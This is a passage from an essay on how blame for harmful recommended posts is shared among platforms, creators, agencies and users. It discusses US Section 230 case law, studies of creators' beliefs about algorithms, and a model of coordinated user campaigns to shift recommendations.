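Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. If a court awards a victim $100,000, the more one defendant pays, the less the others owe. This may be one reason people mistakenly think blame works the same way.

One party's conduct can still reduce another's blame by limiting what she knows or is free to do. Suppose the company knows that most people who share post C never open it, but shows the teacher only the number of views. She is less to blame for her first line, because the company withheld information she needed. The man behind post B has no such excuse, since he could have checked his story before posting it, whatever statistics the company gave him.

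### Whose act is a recommendation in American law?

US courts consider the narrower question of whether recommending a post is the platform's own act or part of publishing someone else's speech. Section 230, a law passed in 1996, generally protects internet services from liability for publishing other people's posts, but not for their own speech.

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a case about Hamas posts, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations, according to Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision*. The Fourth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), in which the daughter of a victim of the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the killer.

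The Third Circuit disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old who died attempting a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about which posts to display. The Third Circuit reasoned that if those choices are the platform's own speech under the Constitution, they are under Section 230 too. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, objects that a right to arrange other people's posts doesn't turn the posts into the platform's speech. The objection is right about the posts' wording, but selecting them can still be the platform's own act.

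Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* covers a lawsuit by two women who say Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages in Myanmar. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta in April 2026, but two judges called for narrower protection, and the women asked for a rehearing.

*Moody* left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In August 2026, a California judge called personalized feeds for minors a "mirror" of their interests and not protected speech, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. The ruling is on appeal. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* suggests that such a feed should still have immunity under Section 230. But immunity determines whom people can sue, and a company that has it can still be morally to blame.

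### What creators could do differently

Urban (2026), in *Learning the algorithm*, analysed 179 YouTube videos about YouTube's algorithm. The videos tend to present visibility as something creators can achieve by studying their statistics, adjusting their strategy and working with discipline. Urban argues that creators can interpret the statistics and form theories about the system, but can't reliably control the results, because the system is probabilistic, has several objectives and keeps changing. Creators still hold themselves responsible for how their videos do, and the system seems responsive enough to keep them trying.

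In *How User Understandings of Algorithmic Governance Serve to Extend the Power*, Bruns (2026) reports on a talk in which Urban presented the same research. Urban argued that learning about the algorithm doesn't necessarily give people more power over it and can draw them further into serving it.

Videos of this kind probably exaggerate how much control creators have, since few people would watch advice on mastering the algorithm if they thought it was impossible. The study also analysed only what the videos claim, not whether their advice works. Some of this kind of advice evidently works, since the teacher's alarmed posts get more views than her mild ones, but she can't tell how well a particular post will do.

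The teacher can't control how many people see her post, but she does control its first line. Urban's findings are therefore a better excuse for unexpected reach than for a misleading opening. If a careless joke reaches a million strangers, the creator may fairly say that she never expected it to, but she did choose the wording.

Creators also differ in how much they depend on the income from their content. The teacher has a salary, so with a milder opening she would lose some readers but not her living. *Constructing Algorithmic Authority* (2025) describes live-streamers in China who work with agencies known as multi-channel networks. Many of the streamers started with little experience, unstable jobs and an urgent need for income, so they couldn't easily experiment to find out how the algorithm worked. They relied on the agencies' explanations, which appealed to them because it reduced their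 uncertainty to have an explanation, whether or not it was accurate. The study describes this reliance as a rational response to the streamers' circumstances.

Suppose one of these streamers insults her viewers because her agency told her the algorithm requires it. She still chooses to insult them, but she might be unable to pay her rent if she refused, and she has no good way to check the advice. The agency has a much weaker excuse because it can compare results across many streamers. Dividing responsibility among only the company, the creator and the users would leave the agency out.

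Creators can also put pressure on the platform. Reynolds and Hallinan (2024), in *User-generated accountability*, studied 250 videos in which YouTubers publicly criticized the company's policies and automated enforcement. Such videos can enlist audiences and get the company's attention. But a creator needs an audience first, and on a ranked platform the size of that audience depends partly on the ranker. The pharmacist, with her few hundred followers, couldn't put much pressure on the company this way.

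### What users can do together

A user can mute accounts that provoke her or switch to a chronological feed, if the platform offers one. This improves her own feed but has almost no effect on anyone else's. Some users also try to influence other people's feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of platforms with recommender systems and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided interacting with it, for this purpose.

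Fedorova and colleagues built a model to find out when a coordinated effort would work. In the model, the platform learns broad patterns in users' tastes from how much they interact with different items. Because its information is limited, it can learn only the strongest patterns, so it may miss the tastes of a minority and show those users whatever the majority likes.

In an invented example, 100 users rate a popular item 1 and a niche item 0, while 16 others do the reverse. The strength of each group's pattern, called a singular value, is the square root of the group's size, so it is 10 for the majority and 4 for the minority. If the platform can detect only patterns stronger than 5, it learns nothing about the minority's taste and shows those 16 users the popular item.

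Now suppose 25 people in the majority give the niche item a rating of 0.8, although it doesn't interest them. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 5.15, so the platform detects it and shows the niche item to the 16 people who like it. The 25 helpers still see the popular item because they rated it higher. If they had given the niche item less than about 0.74, the pattern would have been too weak to detect, and if they had given it more than 1, the platform would have shown it to them too.

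Fedorova and colleagues proved that such efforts can improve recommendations under certain conditions, and tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people track their reading. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books and then simulated a campaign for ten niche books and their authors. The campaigners were 80% of the readers who mostly liked the thirty most popular books. Each added one of the niche books to their records, along with older books by some of the same authors. The campaign could significantly improve recommendations for the niche readers it targeted, with very little effect on the system's overall accuracy.

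In the model, the company benefits too, because its recommendations improve and the extra interactions count as engagement, which may bring in more advertising money. Users who think of their campaign as a protest may therefore be helping the company.

A similar campaign could help calmer posts about schools. If 601 more of the 100,000 similar users had replied to the mild version of post C, its score would have risen to just above 0.42, enough to overtake the alarmed version. But the organizers would have to find posts worth helping and persuade hundreds of people to reply to them, whether or not those people had anything to say. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of a mainstream audience. The man behind post B could use the same method, with friends or fake accounts, to promote his story about the nurses.

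It would be unfair to blame a parent for not organizing such a campaign. She may have some reason to join an existing one if it only takes a few minutes and she trusts the organizers' choice of posts. But the company could put the mild version first by changing two weights, without having to persuade any parents to help.
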